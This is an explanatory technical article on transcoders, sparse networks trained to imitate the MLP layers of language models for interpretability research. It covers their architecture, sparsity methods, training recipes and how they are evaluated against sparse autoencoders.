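# Transcoders: sparse replacements for the MLP layers of transformers

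## What an MLP layer does and why to replace it with a sparse one

A transcoder is a neural network trained to imitate a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input. Researchers give the transcoder many more internal units than the original layer has, and penalise it for using more than a few at a time. If the transcoder imitates the layer well, people can study its computation instead of the layer's. The transcoder's computation is much easier to follow because only a few units are active on any one word.

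Transcoders are a technique from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the steps it computes. Much of the field's early success was in explaining attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, and MLP layers proved harder to explain. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) call them a core problem for tracing a model's computation in fine detail.

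### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments because it is so small, has embeddings of 768 numbers. It passes these vectors through twelve blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. The MLP layer processes each token position separately.

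Neither layer overwrites the vector at a position. Each computes an output of 768 numbers and adds it. With $x_{pre}$ for the vector that enters a block and $x_{mid}$ for the vector halfway through, the two updates are

$$x_{mid} = x_{pre} + \text{Attention}(x_{pre}, \text{earlier positions})$$

$$x_{next} = x_{mid} + \text{MLP}(x_{mid})$$

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Because every layer only adds to it, the stream at any depth is a sum. The vector that reaches the MLP layer of the third block, for instance, is the embedding plus three attention outputs plus two MLP outputs. When a later component takes a dot product with the stream, the result is a sum of dot products, one per earlier output, so a researcher can work out how much each earlier layer contributed. Transcoder circuit analysis depends on this property throughout.

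GPT-2 rescales the stream before passing it to each layer, and researchers who trace contributions usually hold that scale fixed at its value for the given text. Pythia, a family of open models used in much of the transcoder literature, computes attention and MLP outputs in parallel, so its MLP layers receive $x_{pre}$ instead of $x_{mid}$.

### Inside the MLP layer

The MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units, or neurons, and it works in three steps.

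1. **Read.** Each neuron has its own vector of 768 input weights. The dot product of that vector with the residual stream, plus a constant, gives one number per neuron.
2. **Apply the neurons.** A fixed nonlinear function turns each number into the neuron's activation. The simplest such function, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. GPT-2 uses a smoother relative, GELU, which almost never gives exactly zero.
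3. **Write back.** Each neuron also has a vector of 768 output weights. The layer multiplies that vector by the neuron's activation, sums the results over all neurons, and adds the total to the residual stream.

In one line, with $w_i$ and $v_i$ for the input and output weights of neuron $i$, $b_i$ and $c$ for constants, and $\sigma$ for the nonlinear function:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\, v_i + c$$

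Without $\sigma$, the layer would be a single matrix multiplication, and tracing contributions through it would be as easy as tracing them through the residual stream. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has about 4.7 million weights, and the twelve together have about 57 million, nearly half of the model's roughly 120 million.

The formula alone doesn't explain what the layer does, because most neurons contribute something on every token and the typical neuron has no single meaning. If only a few neurons were active on each token and each responded to one recognisable thing, a researcher could explain the layer's output by listing the active neurons, naming them, and noting what each one adds to the stream.

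### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it activates on unrelated things. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) says it is widely recognised that most neurons are polysemantic.

Brian Chen and Chris Olah reported a clear example in *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. They trained a one-layer model under strong pressure to keep its neurons inactive, and they removed the path by which information could bypass the MLP layer. One neuron fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the letter "m" in "diplomacy". No other neuron fired to separate the two cases, but the model still used both. It predicted words such as "was" and "said" after weak activations, and "acy", the rest of the word, after strong ones. Someone who looked only at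 the texts with the highest activations would have labelled this a "diplomacy" neuron and missed the pronouns.

That model was an extreme case, in which the strength of a single activation encoded the distinction. For ordinary models, the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

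For example, suppose a layer has four neurons and represents each concept by a pair of neurons firing together. Four neurons form six pairs, so they can represent six concepts. Each neuron belongs to three pairs, so it responds to three unrelated concepts. The scheme fails when concepts occur together. If the concept for neurons 1 and 2 occurs with the concept for neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons fire, just as they would for the concepts represented by neurons 1 and 3 and neurons 2 and 4. The scheme therefore works only when few concepts are present at once. This is plausibly true of language, since most of the things a text could be about are absent from any given sentence.

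### Sparse autoencoders

If a model stores concepts as patterns across neurons, it makes sense to look for those patterns. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer. Researchers train it to reproduce a vector from inside the model while keeping most of its hidden units at zero. The hidden layer is much wider than the vector. Paulo and colleagues, for example, trained SAEs with between 32,768 and 131,072 hidden units.

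Each hidden unit of an SAE is a feature with two vectors. The encoder vector sets how strongly the feature activates on a given input. The decoder vector is scaled by that activation and added to the reconstruction. In a hypothetical example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an SAE might break the model's internal vector for the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me" into a "personal pronoun" feature, an "indirect object" feature and a "playing sports" feature. Training produces the features without predefined categories, and a person or another language model names them afterwards by looking at the texts on which they activate.

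An SAE can work at any point in a model, but two placements matter for comparisons with transcoders. An MLP-in SAE reconstructs an MLP layer's input vector, and an MLP-out SAE reconstructs the layer's output vector.

SAE features are usually much easier to interpret than neurons, but they may not be the real units of the model's computation. The people who developed SAEs were unsure about this from early on, and the same doubt applies even more strongly to transcoders. Adam Jermyn and others at Anthropic trained SAEs on small networks that classify handwritten digits and found features that looked sensible, many of them templates for different ways of drawing one digit. They found no clear sign that these were "true features" rather than clusters of similar images, and they left open whether features are just a useful abstraction.

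### Circuits, and the step that stays opaque

A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's components that accounts for most of one behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues traced one in an 18-layer model, which completed the made-up acronym in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each fed features that promote the first letter of that word in the correct position, and these fed a feature that promotes the output "DAG".

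How much a circuit explains depends on the components it is built from. Whole layers and attention heads are too coarse, because each contributes to many unrelated behaviours. Neurons are finer-grained but polysemantic. Features are the remaining option, but SAE features become a problem when a circuit has to cross an MLP layer.

Suppose a researcher has trained an MLP-in SAE and an MLP-out SAE for the same layer, and wants to know which input features produce a particular output feature. Write $f$ for the encoder vector of that output feature. The layer's effect on it is

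$$f \cdot \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} (f \cdot v_i)\, \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i) + f \cdot c$$

If $f$ lined up with the output weights of one neuron and was perpendicular to those of all the others, a single term would remain and the researcher could inspect it. But SAE features are generally spread over a very large number of neurons on both sides of the layer. An input feature slightly changes the input to thousands of neurons, each neuron applies its own nonlinearity, and thousands of small outputs add up to the output feature. Knowing what the two features mean gives almost no help in understanding how the layer gets from one to the other. The researcher can still suppress the input feature on a given text and measure the effect on the output feature, or approximate that effect with gradients, but the result may not hold for other texts.

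Paulo and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the purpose of SAEs, which compress the vectors that pass through a model but do not model what its components do to those vectors. A transcoder instead models the computation of an MLP layer. It has the same overall form as the layer, a sum of output vectors each scaled by a simple function of the input, but with far more terms, nearly all of them zero on any given token. Each feature reads from the residual stream with one encoder vector, applies one nonlinearity, and writes to the stream with one decoder vector. Because the stream is a sum, a feature in one layer connects to a feature in a later layer through a dot product, so researchers can trace the connection without analyzing the MLP's neurons.

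A transcoder can closely match an MLP layer's outputs while computing them in a different way. SAEs mostly avoid this risk because they are used to describe a vector as a sum of features, whereas transcoders are used to explain a computation. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their replacement for a model's MLP layers may use different mechanisms from the original. They therefore test the circuits they find by perturbing features inside the original model and checking whether the effects agree with the circuit. They report broad agreement, with some deviations.

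### Where the idea came from

The earliest version was an experimental option in *dictionary_learning*, a code library for training SAEs that Dunefsky and colleagues date to 2023. Marks, Karvonen and Mueller credit the suggestion to Max Li and call the resulting networks "MLP stretchers". The idea was that a model's features might be the neurons that a sufficiently large version of the model would have, so one could try to find them by stretching an MLP layer into a much wider one. In the library's example, the original layer has 1,024 neurons and the stretched version has 16,384. The developers thought the results "seemed decent" but did not take the idea further.

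In January 2024, Adly Templeton and three colleagues at Anthropic described similar experiments in a short note titled "Predicting Future Activations". They tried three variations. The first predicted the activations of the MLP layer's neurons from the inputs to the nonlinearity $\sigma$. The second predicted the MLP layer's final output from the residual stream before the layer, which is the design later called a transcoder. The third, which they had barely begun, attempted the same for attention. Both MLP versions gave interpretable features, though the team could not yet tell whether these were better or worse than those of an ordinary SAE. They did see a major benefit for circuit analysis, because the new network's input weights combine directly with the outputs of earlier layers and its output weights with the inputs of later ones. Anthropic asked readers to treat the collection of notes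 in which this one appeared like remarks at a lab meeting, so the note is more a proposal than evidence.

Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda published the first detailed study of transcoders, initially as an online account in April 2024 and then as a paper in June. For the paper, they trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and on Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, compared them with SAEs, and developed a way to trace circuits through the transcoders. Paulo and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, who were not involved in the study, also describe it as the first rigorous evaluation of the idea. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic based their attribution graphs on a variant in which each feature can write to the outputs of its own MLP layer and all later ones. These graphs are diagrams of the steps that lead from a prompt to one token of a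 model's output.

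## The architecture, the loss and the training recipe

A transcoder works in the same three steps as the MLP layer it imitates. Given an input vector $x$, it computes a list $z$ of feature activations and turns that list into a prediction of the MLP layer's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each row of $W_{enc}$ is the encoder vector of one feature, and the column of $W_{dec}$ with the same index is its decoder vector. The vector $b_{enc}$ holds one constant per feature. If a feature's constant is −0.5, the dot product of its encoder vector with $x$ must exceed 0.5 for the feature to activate. The vector $b_{dec}$ is a constant offset that the transcoder adds to its output on every token.

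With $d_i$ for the decoder vector of feature $i$, the prediction is a sum:

$$\text{TC}(x) = \sum_i z_i\, d_i + b_{dec}$$

This is the formula for the MLP layer with more terms, nearly all of them zero on any given token.

### Where it reads and what it predicts

Dunefsky and colleagues feed the transcoder the output of LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before each layer. The original layer's neurons take the same input, so a researcher can compare an encoder vector directly with a neuron's input weights, and the transcoder doesn't have to learn the rescaling. The training target is the MLP layer's output, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

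Most later transcoders also read after LayerNorm and predict the MLP output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoders of this kind for Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Some newer models, such as Google's open Gemma 3 family, normalise a second time between the MLP layer and the residual stream. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) had to correct for the weights of that second normalisation before comparing features with neurons.

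### The loss

The language model stays frozen during training. Researchers run it over a large body of text, record what the MLP layer receives and returns at each token position, and fit the transcoder to these pairs. For one pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{TC}(x) = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the prediction. The second is the sum of all feature activations, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that researchers choose before training. Researchers want to limit the number of active features, or L0, but L0 changes in whole steps and so has no useful gradient. They therefore penalize the sum instead.

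For comparison, the loss of an MLP-in SAE is

$$\mathcal{L}_{SAE}(x) = \|x - \text{SAE}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The loss for an SAE trained on the MLP input $x$ differs from the transcoder's only in the target of the error term, which is $x$ instead of $\text{MLP}(x)$. An MLP-out SAE has the same target as the transcoder, but it receives $\text{MLP}(x)$ as its input, while the transcoder receives $x$.

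The transcoder's loss doesn't include the activations of the original neurons. Two transcoders that predict the output equally well and have the same total activation get the same loss, even if only one has features that match something inside the layer.

### A forward pass by hand

In this invented example, the model's vectors have two numbers and the transcoder has three features. The input is $x = (2, 1)$, and $b_{dec}$ is zero.

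| Feature | Encoder vector | Bias | Dot product plus bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −1.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0 |

Only feature 1 activates. Its decoder vector is (1, 1), so the transcoder predicts 1.5 × (1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5). Suppose the real MLP layer returns (1.6, 1.2). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the sparsity penalty is 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015, and the total loss is 0.115.

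Gradient descent would now raise the first number in feature 1's decoder vector and lower the second. It would not change features 2 and 3, because ReLU is flat below zero, so a small change to their encoder vectors would not affect the output.

The example also shows how $\lambda$ determines the number of active features. Suppose a fourth feature had a decoder vector of length one that pointed along the remaining error, (0.1, −0.3). An activation of about 0.32 would remove the whole error of 0.10 and add 0.32 × $\lambda$ to the sparsity penalty. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the added penalty is only about 0.003, so activating the feature lowers the loss. As $\lambda$ rises, the best activation for this feature falls, and above a $\lambda$ of about 0.63 the loss is lowest with the feature off. A larger $\lambda$ therefore turns off more of the features that make only small corrections.

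### How large a transcoder is

Dunefsky and colleagues gave every transcoder 32 times as many features as its input has dimensions. For GPT-2 small, this is 32 × 768 = 24,576 features. Each feature has 768 encoder weights and 768 decoder weights, so the transcoder for one layer has about 37.7 million weights, compared with about 4.7 million in the MLP layer it approximates. Transcoders for all twelve layers have about 453 million weights, nearly four times as many as the whole model.

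The ratio has grown since then, and the Qwen-3 transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 features per layer. The four-billion-parameter Qwen-3 4B has 36 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers, so its transcoders have about 30 billion weights in total. A sparse explanation of a model is therefore small only on a single input, where a reader has to look at a few dozen features per layer.

Two variants change the architecture. Paulo and colleagues introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a term $W_{skip}\,x$ directly from input to output, so that the features don't have to reproduce the linear part of the layer's behaviour. The cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues used for their attribution graphs, gives each feature a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a code library for training cross-layer transcoders, notes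 that their size grows with the square of the number of layers.

### Three ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty in the loss above was the standard method in 2024. Most transcoders since then have used either TopK or JumpReLU. All three methods keep most features at zero, but each lets researchers control something different.

The L1 penalty is proportional to the total feature activation, with a coefficient $\lambda$. Researchers choose $\lambda$ before training and find out only afterward how many features are active. For one layer of Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues got about 44 active features per token from a transcoder with $\lambda = 5.5 \times 10^{-5}$. An SAE on the same layer's input had about 48, even with a larger $\lambda$ of $7.0 \times 10^{-5}$.

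The penalty on activations also makes them too small, an effect called shrinkage. In the example above, with the decoder vector fixed at (1, 1), the squared error for an activation $a$ is $(1.6 - a)^2 + (1.2 - a)^2$, which is smallest at $a = 1.4$. Adding the penalty $\lambda a$ moves the minimum to $a = 1.4 - \lambda/4$. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the difference is negligible, but at $\lambda = 0.4$ the best activation is 1.3, so the prediction falls short of the best fit even though the right feature is active.

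Training can also lower the penalty without making anything sparser. For example, halving feature 1's encoder vector and bias while doubling its decoder vector halves its contribution to the penalty but leaves the output unchanged. The usual remedies are to hold every decoder vector at length one, or to multiply each activation by the length of its decoder vector inside the penalty. Shabalin and Piotrowski use the second.

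**TopK** keeps the $k$ largest values of $W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}$ and sets the rest to zero. It usually comes with a ReLU, so that it never keeps a negative value. With $k = 1$, the example gives the same result as before. Because $k$ sets the number of active features, the loss needs no penalty, and shrinkage disappears. Paulo and colleagues, who brought TopK from SAEs to transcoders, trained with $k$ at 32, 64 and 128.

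Because TopK fixes the number of active features, a token on which the layer does very little gets as many features as one on which it does a lot. The same number can also suit some layers better than others. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B with ten active features in every layer. The transcoders left 5 to 12 per cent of the output's variance unexplained in the first few layers and over 40 per cent in some middle layers. Under TopK, whether a feature activates also depends on how strongly the other features respond, not just on its own encoder vector and bias.

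A relaxed version, BatchTopK, sets one limit on active features for all the tokens in a training batch, so that difficult tokens can use more features. A single prompt has no batch to select from, so researchers have to replace the selection with a cutoff for each feature, which they estimate after training. Zhuo and colleagues found that their cutoffs were too high because they had estimated each one only from batches in which the feature was active. The number of active features per token, summed over all layers, fell from 360 to 289, and the unexplained variance rose from 27.0 to 29.0 per cent.

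**JumpReLU.** Here each feature has a threshold $\tau$ that training adjusts. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), which applies cross-layer transcoders to image models, gives the definition:

$$\text{JumpReLU}(h) = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } h > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a feature has a value of 1.5 on the texts it should respond to and 0.3 on irrelevant ones. With a plain ReLU, training can reduce the 0.3 to zero only by lowering the bias by 0.3, which also reduces the 1.5 to 1.2. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 sets the weak activation to zero and leaves the strong one at 1.5. The number of active features can vary from token to token.

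The jump makes the threshold hard to train. A tiny change to the threshold has no effect on the output unless some value lies exactly at it, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Researchers therefore use a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial gradient for values near the threshold. Shabalin and Piotrowski, for example, apply it in a window of width 2.0 centred on the threshold.

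JumpReLU also still needs a penalty to push the thresholds up. Their penalty for a feature with activation $z_j$ and decoder vector $d_j$ is

$$\lambda \tanh(4\, z_j \|d_j\|)$$

The function $\tanh$ rises from zero and levels off at one. A feature that contributes a vector of length 0.1 adds 0.38$\lambda$ to the loss, while one that contributes a vector of length 1 or 10 adds almost exactly $\lambda$. The penalty is thus close to a count of active features and does very little to shrink large activations. *CLT-Forge* and *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* use the same function.

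Researchers cannot set L0 in advance with such a penalty. Zhuo and colleagues tried a version with a target of 360 active features per token. Their penalty was proportional to the squared distance from the target, so its effect weakened as the count approached the target, and the count stalled at 452.

Anyone who downloads a transcoder has to know which activation function it uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a published skip transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B whose release did not state the function. It left 15 per cent of the output's variance unexplained when run with TopK and 99 per cent when run with ReLU. Published descriptions can also conflict. Hanna and Ameisen describe the Qwen-3 transcoders as ReLU, while Shabalin and Piotrowski list them as JumpReLU.

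### Dead features

A dead feature never activates, so it takes up memory without helping to explain what the MLP computes. Features 2 and 3 in the example received no update because they were off. A feature that is off on every training token never receives an update from the prediction error, so it stays off. Sparsity makes dead features more likely because the penalty or the selection keeps pushing features towards zero.

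The share of dead features varies greatly between recipes. Zhuo and colleagues compared JumpReLU and TopK using the same model, data and width, and found that 41.2 per cent of the JumpReLU features were dead, compared with about 3 per cent of the TopK features. However, the two recipes also used different methods to reduce dead features. JumpReLU was sensitive to the penalty coefficient, and many features died if sparsity increased too quickly, so a better-tuned JumpReLU run might narrow the gap.

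Published transcoders show a similar tendency. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the share of features that activated at least once on a sample of web text, in a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. The share was 63 to 81 per cent for six JumpReLU transcoders on Gemma 3 with 262,144 features each, 85 to 99 per cent for the Qwen-3 transcoders, and 97 and 99 per cent for two TopK transcoders on Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama transcoders are also narrower, with 32,000 and 131,000 features, so the sparsity function need not be the cause. Some of the features that didn't activate may be too rare to appear in the sample.

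Researchers have several remedies.

- *Resampling* gives dead features a new start. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version for SAEs: for each dead feature, the training code finds the input in the current batch with the largest reconstruction error and resets the feature from it. The code skips this step if more than 80 per cent of features are dead. A transcoder would need two vectors for each reset, because its encoder reads the layer's input while its error lies in the layer's output.
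- *An auxiliary loss* asks dead features to predict the error that the live ones leave behind, which gives them a gradient. Zhuo and colleagues add this loss with a weight of 1/32 and count a feature as dead after about 8 million tokens without an activation. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the same weight and a limit of 10 million tokens.
- *A pre-activation penalty*, common with JumpReLU, charges a feature for how far its value lies below the threshold. Every inactive feature then drifts slowly upwards until it activates on something. Shabalin and Piotrowski give it a weight of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, small enough not to undo the sparsity.
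- *A slow start* lets many features activate early in training and tightens the limit later.

The evidence for a slow start is mixed. Zhengfu He and colleagues reported in 2024 that it prevented dead features in SAEs. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), which trains a related TopK encoder for a different purpose, reports no such benefit. The number of active features in that encoder dropped substantially during training, and only an auxiliary loss raised it again.

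The random starting values also matter. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK training pipeline, the encoder vectors start at the same length for every transcoder width, while in their JumpReLU pipeline they start shorter in wider transcoders. At a width of one million features, nearly every TopK feature stayed active, but in the JumpReLU run 66 per cent of the features that do not copy a single neuron ended with decoder vectors shorter than 0.1. They attribute this to the short starting vectors combined with the sparsity penalty, though the two pipelines also differ in other ways. They also report fewer dead features when the encoder vectors start in the directions of the layer's own neurons.

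### The recipe of 2024

Dunefsky and colleagues used the plain L1 loss without resampling. They trained each transcoder on 60 million tokens from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, in sequences of 128 tokens. They used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Every run used the same random seed, so all transcoders and SAEs were trained on the data in the same order.

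The reported batch size is 4,096 examples, with each example described as a window of 128 tokens. At that size, 60 million tokens would fill only about 114 batches. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so most weights could hardly have moved by more than 0.002 in total. A batch of 4,096 token positions makes more sense and gives about 14,600 updates.

Training one transcoder on a single A100, a data-centre GPU, took from 30 minutes for GPT-2 small to 3.5 hours for Pythia-1.4B, and used about 16 to 60 gigabytes of memory. At that rate, all twelve layers of GPT-2 small take about six hours. Dunefsky and colleagues chose the learning rate and $\lambda$ largely by trial and error, and for the GPT-2 transcoders they made about 200 extra runs whose results they did not use in the paper. At half an hour each, those runs took roughly 100 hours of GPU time.

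### What recipes of 2025 and 2026 do differently

The table compares the 2024 recipe with four later ones. Zhuo and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, and their number of active features is the total across all 36 layers.

| Recipe | Sparsity | Training tokens | Learning rate | Tokens per update | Against dead features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunefsky and colleagues | L1 | 60 million | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 4,096 | nothing |
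| Paulo and colleagues | TopK, 32 to 128 active | 8 billion | not given | about 131,000 | no auxiliary loss |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski, TopK | TopK, from 256 down to 32 active | about 490 million | $10^{-2}$ | 32,768 | slow start |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski, JumpReLU | JumpReLU with tanh penalty | 400 million | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 32,768 | pre-activation penalty |
| Zhuo and colleagues | TopK, from 3,600 down to 360 active | 3.2 billion | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 32,768 | auxiliary loss, slow start |

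The learning rates are hard to compare because the optimisers differ. Shabalin and Piotrowski use Dion for their TopK runs. Dion is a recent optimiser that makes the directions of each matrix update perpendicular and equal in size, and it works with much larger learning rates than Adam does.

The clearest change is in the amount of data, with Paulo and colleagues training on more than 130 times as many tokens as Dunefsky and colleagues. One reason to use more data is that features in wide transcoders activate rarely. With 262,144 features and 32 active per token, the average feature activates once in about 8,000 tokens, and rare features far less often. A dataset of 60 million tokens would provide 60 training examples for a feature that activates once per million tokens.

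Training recipes now introduce sparsity gradually. Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK pipeline starts with 256 active features, reduces the number to 32 between steps 1,500 and 10,000, and keeps it there until training ends at step 15,000. Zhuo and colleagues reduce the number of active features over the first quarter of training. In the JumpReLU pipeline, the penalty coefficient rises steadily from 0 to 10 over the whole run.

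Several teams also remove unusual tokens. The first token of a text often produces far larger vectors than any other token, and because the loss squares the error, a few such vectors can dominate a batch. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* drops the special marker at the start of each text because it made training unstable. Zhuo and colleagues discard every token whose vector is more than 20 times as long as the batch average in any layer, and almost all of these are first tokens.

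Their recipe adds two steps that Dunefsky and colleagues do not describe. They rescale the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer to the same average length, so that an error in one layer counts about as much as an error in another. If a separate transcoder is trained for each layer, rescaling also makes it more likely that one learning rate and one penalty will suit them all. They also store token positions from many texts in a large buffer and draw each batch from it at random. Neighbouring tokens share a topic, so a batch from only a few texts would keep updating the same features.

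Starting values have changed too. Paulo and colleagues set the decoder matrix to zero and $b_{dec}$ to the average output of the MLP layer. Their transcoder therefore predicts that average for every token at the first step, and training then adjusts the features to improve on it. With random decoder vectors, part of early training is spent undoing random predictions.

The compute needed for training now depends mainly on the type of transcoder. The per-layer runs by Shabalin and Piotrowski use only about eight times as many tokens as the runs of 2024, whereas Zhuo and colleagues timed training for their cross-layer transcoder on 128 GPUs. Zhuo and colleagues could cut the time per step to about a third because TopK fixes the number of active features, which lets the program fetch only the decoder vectors of those features and skip multiplying by the rest.

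How long to train is still a matter of judgement. Zhuo and colleagues chose 3.2 billion tokens because the reconstruction loss had levelled off by then. The loss curves in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* flatten after about 4,000 steps. But common features dominate the loss, so it can level off while other features are still poorly trained. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many features were still close to their random starting directions after 15,000 steps of TopK training.

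## Measuring what the replacement costs compared with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse transcoder can't fully reproduce an MLP layer's output, so a model performs slightly worse when it runs on the transcoder's predictions. Researchers measure this decline, and the sparsity gained in exchange, with three metrics: L0, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and the spliced-in loss. The same metrics apply to SAEs, so researchers can also use them to check whether a transcoder degrades the model more than an SAE would.

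### L0, FVU and spliced-in loss

**L0** is the mean number of features active per token. To measure it, a researcher runs the transcoder over a body of text, counts the nonzero activations at each position and averages the counts. At an L0 of 40, accounting for the layer's output on a typical token means looking at about 40 features.

**FVU** is the squared error of the prediction, divided by the error of a very crude prediction. With $y$ for the target vector, $\hat{y}$ for the prediction and $\bar{y}$ for the target's average over the dataset,

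$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \bar{y}\|_2^2}$$

A perfect prediction has an FVU of 0. Predicting the average every time gives an FVU of 1, and worse predictions exceed 1.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which describes a set of SAEs and transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, divides the error by the squared length of the target instead of its variance. Suppose the target has a mean squared length of 10, and half of that comes from a constant offset. A mean squared error of 1 then leaves 20 per cent of the target unexplained under the formula above and 10 per cent under the one in *Llama Scope*. Figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

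**Spliced-in loss** measures how the language model's predictions are affected when the transcoder's output replaces the MLP layer's output and the rest of the model runs as usual. It is the model's next-token loss under this replacement, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over the text.

A run of the intact model gives the best-case bound, and a run with the layer mean-ablated gives the worst. Mean ablation replaces the layer's output on every token with its average over the dataset. A transcoder with every feature off could match mean ablation by outputting that average through $b_{dec}$.

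In an invented example, the intact model has a loss of 3.30, mean-ablating one MLP layer raises it to 3.50, and splicing in a transcoder gives 3.34. The share of the loss that the transcoder recovers is

$$\frac{3.50 - 3.34}{3.50 - 3.30} = 0.80$$

or 80 per cent. In terms of probability, an increase of 0.04 means that the model gives the correct token about 4 per cent less probability than before, as a geometric average. Ablating the layer costs about 18 per cent.

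The percentage recovered depends heavily on the loss in the worst case. If the researcher set the layer's output to zero instead of its average, and the loss rose to 4.30, the same transcoder would recover 96 per cent. In a layer that matters less, where mean ablation raises the loss by only 0.05, a transcoder that raised it by 0.04 would recover 20 per cent. The increase in loss is easier to interpret, and a percentage reported without it can make a transcoder look better or worse than it is.

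FVU and spliced-in loss can also disagree, because FVU weights errors in all directions equally, while later layers may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which describes a large set of open SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses the increase in loss as its main measure and FVU as a secondary one. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a layer's most active neurons, with a trained linear correction, kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, despite a much higher FVU. They used KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

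The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A replacement can therefore change many predictions and leave the average loss unchanged or even lower. When SAEs trained on a base model were put into the chat version of the same model, Lieberum and colleagues found that the loss sometimes fell on the users' side of the conversations. The SAEs were not more faithful to the chat model in those cases. Lieberum and colleagues attribute the drop to chat training, which gives a model no reason to predict what users write and so left the original model room to improve.

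Results also vary with the text, so a comparison between a transcoder and an SAE needs to use the same evaluation text for both. Lieberum and colleagues found that their SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. When He and colleagues trained on passages of 1,024 tokens and tested on documents of 8,192, the reconstruction error in the last 1,024 tokens was 12 per cent higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55.

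### Comparing curves instead of single results

A researcher can usually lower the loss by allowing more active features, so comparing one transcoder with one SAE is rarely enough. Suppose a transcoder has an L0 of 40 and a spliced-in loss of 3.34, and an SAE for the same layer has an L0 of 80 and a loss of 3.33. The SAE has the lower loss but uses twice as many active features. If a second SAE with an L0 of 40 has a loss of 3.36, the transcoder is better at that sparsity, but it could still be worse at an L0 of 80.

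Researchers train several transcoders and several SAEs, each with a different sparsity penalty or number of active features, and plot loss against L0. Each method's Pareto frontier is the curve formed by the points that none of its other points beat on both measures. At a given L0, the method with the lower curve is better. The curves can cross, in which case which method is better depends on how many features a person is willing to look at.

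The transcoder and the SAE must also have the same number of features. He et al. and Lieberum et al. both found that wider SAEs reconstruct better at the same L0, so comparing a wide transcoder with a narrow SAE would give the transcoder an advantage unrelated to its training objective.

### Which SAE is the right comparison

Researchers splice in an MLP-out SAE at the same place as a transcoder, since both are trained to reproduce the MLP layer's output. The intact loss, the mean-ablated loss and the denominator of FVU are therefore the same for both. An MLP-in SAE's errors pass through the original MLP layer, which can enlarge or suppress them, so the resulting loss partly reflects how the layer transforms those errors.

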